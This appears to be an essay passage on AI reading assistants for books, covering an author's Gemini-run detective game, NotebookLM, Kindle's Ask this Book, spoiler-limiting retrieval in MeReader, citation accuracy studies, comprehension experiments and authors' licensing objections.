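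Johnson calls all four answers exemplary but prints only one. A single good example is easy to get. Even if each answer had only a 30% chance of being good, independently of the others, the chance of at least one good answer in four would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The example also doesn't show how many other cases of foreshadowing the model missed, or whether a retrieval system would have found the same ones. To find out, an author would have to list the passages before asking, then count how many the model found, ideally with several books and several authors.

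### A detective game from a 400-word prompt

Johnson also turned the published book into a game. The player plays as Joseph Faurot, a pioneer of forensic detection who is investigating a crime in a Soho loft in 1911. Gemini 1.5 Pro runs the game, using text from the book and a prompt of about 400 words.

The prompt gives the model the culprit and the evidence, with instructions for withholding them. The player has ten actions to find fingerprints on a pane of glass, take them to police headquarters and match them to a suspect. The model must not reveal the fingerprints too soon, and if the player strays, it should steer the story back towards what really happened. It also explains the history along the way, lists possible actions only on request, and reports how many actions are left.

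Johnson points out that the host has to track what the player knows, what they have learned and what they only suspect, while keeping an invented timeline going alongside the real one. He has played more than a dozen times and found the game remarkably true to the central facts. But he already knew the solution, and he gives no count of errors or of clues revealed too early.

The game is better evidence that a model can follow instructions and keep track of a player than that it can read a whole book. The prompt limits the model to the facts "as conveyed in chapter", so Johnson may have loaded only the part about this case. He made a similar game about the Cuban Missile Crisis from a Wikipedia entry, which is far shorter than a book.

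Johnson's essay calls the policeman at the crime scene Fitzpatrick, but his prompt calls him Fitzgerald. He admits that his memory of a book he has written is blurry, so even an author should check a model's answers against the text rather than rely on memory.

### What current tools give the model

Google renamed NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook in July 2026. According to 9to5Google (2026), more than 30 million people and 600,000 organisations use it. Readers upload sources and ask questions about them, and the answers link to the passages they draw on.

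NotebookLM combines a large context window with retrieval. Agrawal (2025), in *Chat in NotebookLM*, announced that the chat would use Gemini's full million-token window on every plan. The same post describes a retrieval and ranking step, in which the tool turns a question into several intermediate ones and collects material for each. Agrawal doesn't say whether the model receives the whole book when it fits in the window, so readers asking about themes can't assume that the model has received every chapter.

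Readers can also give the chat a role. Agrawal suggests, for example, a "Game Master" who presents a scenario with a limited number of steps, such as ten, much like Johnson's game. Google's *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* describes a more recent upgrade that lets the tool write and run code on a reader's sources. That could help with questions about frequency, such as how often a name appears in each chapter.

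In August 2026, Google began letting readers add selected ebooks bought from Google Play Books to a notebook, then ask questions or generate quizzes and audio discussions (Johnson and Houghteling, 2026, *Expert Intelligence*). The service started with more than 100,000 books from publishers including Macmillan and Penguin Random House. The announcement's examples are about applying advice, such as planning a family's meals with Michael Pollan's *Food Rules*, and none is about following a novel.

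Amazon's Kindle features are closer to guiding in the sense used here. Amazon (2025) describes three of them:

- **Recaps** summarises books in a series that the reader has already finished.
- **Story So Far** summarises the current book up to the point the reader has reached.
- **Ask this Book** answers questions about the plot, characters and themes. A reader highlights a passage and picks a suggested question or types one.

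Ask this Book bases its answers on the text up to the reader's position, unless the reader chooses to ask about the entire book. The features cover thousands of best-selling English-language ebooks in the United States. Ask this Book launched in the iOS app in December 2025, and TechRadar's *Amazon’s ‘Ask this book’ feature is finally rolling out to Kindles* reports that it is now reaching the latest Kindles, though perhaps not every model or region.

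Audiobooks are getting similar features. Audible begins a broad US rollout of Ask a Question and Recaps in December 2026, according to Entangled Text's *Audible adds AI-voiced audiobook overviews as Recaps and Ask a Question widen* (2026). The audio company ElevenLabs lets readers discuss a book with AI bots and calls this "a personal book club", according to Semafor's *Pushback from authors’ groups over AI ‘book clubs’* (2026).

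Open-source tools are easier to inspect. *MeReader* (Efaz, Bub and Podder, 2026) presents a reading assistant that runs entirely on the reader's own computer. The paper compares it with an AI plugin for the ebook reader KOReader, which gives the model only the most recent 100,000 characters, roughly 60 pages. When a reader of *Moby-Dick* reached the musket scene, the text that plugin gave the model would no longer include the scenes with the inn and the oath.

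| Tool | How the model gets the text | Limit at the reader's position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Notebook | Retrieval and ranking, with a million-token window | A custom instruction |
| Kindle's Ask this Book | Not disclosed | Yes, unless the reader asks about the entire book |
| KOReader's AI plugin | The most recent 100,000 characters | Yes |
| MeReader | Retrieval from the pages already read | Yes |

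### Keeping the ending back

In Johnson's game, the solution is in the context window throughout, and the model is instructed not to reveal it. MeReader instead withholds text the reader hasn't reached. It divides a book into units of 1,000 characters and tags each chunk with its unit. Before each search, it excludes chunks from units beyond the reader's current one. It searches the remaining text with a combination of vector retrieval, keyword search, searches with reworded questions and a search of summaries, then gives the model up to six passages. If the passages don't contain the requested information, the model has to reply that it isn't available so far.

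*ArcANE* (2026) applies the same kind of filter to agents that play characters from novels. It retrieves passages only from chapters up to the moment of the question, so a character can't draw on events that haven't happened yet.

Efaz and colleagues tested MeReader on *1984*, *Of Mice and Men* and *The Death of Ivan Ilych*. Ten small and medium-sized models each answered 30 comprehension questions and 30 questions meant to draw out spoilers. In one of the spoiler questions, a reader just over halfway through *1984* asks about the glass paperweight that Winston bought. The answer fails if it contains a forbidden word or phrase, such as "smashed" or "hearth-stone".

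Efaz and colleagues conclude that the boundary prevents leaks, but they give no leak rate. Their check looks for forbidden words, so it would miss a leak worded differently, such as an answer that the paperweight is later "shattered". Filtering the text also doesn't remove what a model remembers from training. All three books are famous, so a model may know how they end without retrieving any passages. Spoiler control of this kind should work best on a new or obscure book.

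Amazon advertised Ask this Book as spoiler-free, but at first it answered from the full text. After complaints about spoilers, Amazon appears to have limited it to the pages already read, according to an update quoted by Writer Beware (2025), a blog that alerts authors to problems in publishing. With that limit, the feature often replied that it didn't have the information. Amazon now lets readers choose between the pages read so far and the entire book, which is a reasonable compromise because someone rereading a book doesn't need protection from spoilers.

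Readers who use other tools can get much the same protection by uploading only the chapters they have finished. They lose advice that depends on the ending, but the model can then spoil later chapters only from memory or by guessing correctly.

### Following a citation back to the page

Readers can check a guide that cites pages, as long as the citations are correct. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) compared three tools on questions about a set of documents and found invented or unsupported statements in 2 of NotebookLM's 15 answers, 6 of ChatGPT's 15 and 4 of Gemini's 10. The paper attributes NotebookLM's lower rate to its retrieval and explicit citations. Its advantage was clearest when a question concerned two particular documents. With so few answers, chance may explain part of the gap.

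Quotations can still be inaccurate. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports a test with 102 articles in which NotebookLM altered seven quotations and attributed some statements to the wrong source. A text search of the source would catch an altered quotation immediately.

Missing passages are harder to spot, because citations show only what the tool used. *Annotating References to Mythological Entities in French Literature* (2024) describes asking NotebookLM for passages in literary texts. At first the tool reported when it found nothing, but after a few similar requests it made up examples. By December 2024, it made up fewer examples but tended to return too few passages. Missing passages are safer than invented ones for a reader looking up a half-remembered scene, but a reader tracing a motif might get correct links to only ten of fifty relevant passages.

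### What readers remember afterwards

None of this shows that a guide helps readers understand a book better. The controlled studies so far have used short passages, and their results are mostly discouraging.

The largest of these studies took place in seven schools in England. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, had 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 study two history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis. Every pupil studied one passage with a chatbot. For the other passage, one group took notes and a second group had both a chatbot and a notepad. Three days later, the pupils took a test without any help. The analysis covers 344 of them.

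| Average score | Group 1: chatbot | Group 1: notes | Group 2: chatbot | Group 2: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts retained (out of 20) | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Taking notes beat using the chatbot on every measure, by 0.44 standard deviations for facts, 0.38 for comprehension and 0.21 for free recall. Taking notes while using the chatbot improved on the chatbot alone by only 0.13 for facts and 0.14 for comprehension, and not at all for free recall. One likely reason is that some pupils copied the chatbot's answers into their notes. For about a quarter of the pupils who had both, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the chatbot's answers.

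But in the first group, more pupils preferred the chatbot (42%) than taking notes (27%), and they rated the chatbot as more helpful. Only six of their 4,929 messages questioned whether it could be trusted. Satisfaction scores are therefore poor evidence of learning. This applies to the 50% improvement in satisfaction that Google reports for NotebookLM's answers from larger numbers of sources. The study had no group that only read the passages, so it can't show whether the chatbot was better or worse than no help.

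A second experiment tested how people perform once AI help is removed. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 201 adults for a reading test and analysed the results of 168. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for five questions like those in the SAT, a US college admissions test. Everyone then answered three more questions without GPT-5. Those who had used it got 76% right, compared with 89% for the others, an effect of 0.42 standard deviations. They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1%.

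The session took about 13 minutes, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. The effect may also depend on how people use the help. In a related experiment with fractions, participants who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI (77%). The participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result favours a guide that gives hints, as Johnson's game does.

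A tool can also ask the questions itself. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) notes that few studies of AI reading tools measure comprehension. It cites one in which students who received practice questions from an assistant scored higher than students who wrote their own without help. In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025), participants spent two weeks reading research papers with a tool that required them to answer critical-thinking questions but made highlighting and commenting optional.

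*Evaluating Epistemic Guardrails in AI Reading Assistants* (2026) argues that such assistants should preserve the reader's role as interpreter, and that a polished explanation that comes too quickly may not help comprehension. The school experiment gives that argument some support. With a novel, an assistant following this approach would ask the reader why Starbuck puts the musket back before offering an interpretation. But nobody in these studies read a whole book, where the main difficulty may be remembering chapter 16 when reading chapter 40. A feature like Story So Far could well help with that, but it would need to be tested separately.

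### A search feature or a new kind of book?

Authors have objected more to these tools being added without permission than to how well they work. Amazon added Ask this Book without asking authors or publishers. According to Writer Beware, an Amazon spokesperson told the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch that the feature is always on, with no way to opt out.

The Authors Guild, which represents US writers, argues that the feature turns books into interactive products similar to annotated editions. It says this is a new format that most publishing contracts don't cover, and that Amazon should therefore ask permission and pay. It also fears that an unlicensed feature from the dominant ebook seller will undercut a growing market for licensed ones.

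Amazon replied that Ask this Book extends the search function that Kindle apps already have and needs no licence. It says that the feature uses a book's text only as a prompt, and that it doesn't keep the text or train the underlying model on it. It also says that readers have long looked up the same questions online, which takes them out of the book and may expose them to spoilers. The Guild suspects that the feature uses retrieval-augmented generation, which companies typically license, but Amazon hasn't confirmed this. *Amazon Has Constrained “Ask This Book”* (Cader, 2025) reported changes to the feature, but the Guild still wanted a licence after them.

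Amazon's comparison with search is most convincing for local questions, such as where a character first appears. The feature then does what a search box does, only more conveniently. An explanation of how loyalty changes over a whole novel is new writing based on the book, which a search box doesn't produce. The option to ask about the entire book therefore strengthens the Guild's case, whatever a court might decide.

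The Kindle offers a precedent for a compromise. In 2009, Amazon gave it a text-to-speech feature for ebooks, and rights holders complained that the feature infringed audio rights. Amazon insisted that it was legal but soon let them decide, title by title, whether to allow it.

Other services already offer more control. Authors who publish audiobooks through ACX, Audible's production marketplace, can opt out of Recaps and Ask a Question. Google says it worked out its controls for Expert Intelligence with authors and publishers. Readers must own a book through Google Play Books to use it in a notebook, and anyone they share the notebook with has to buy a separate copy.
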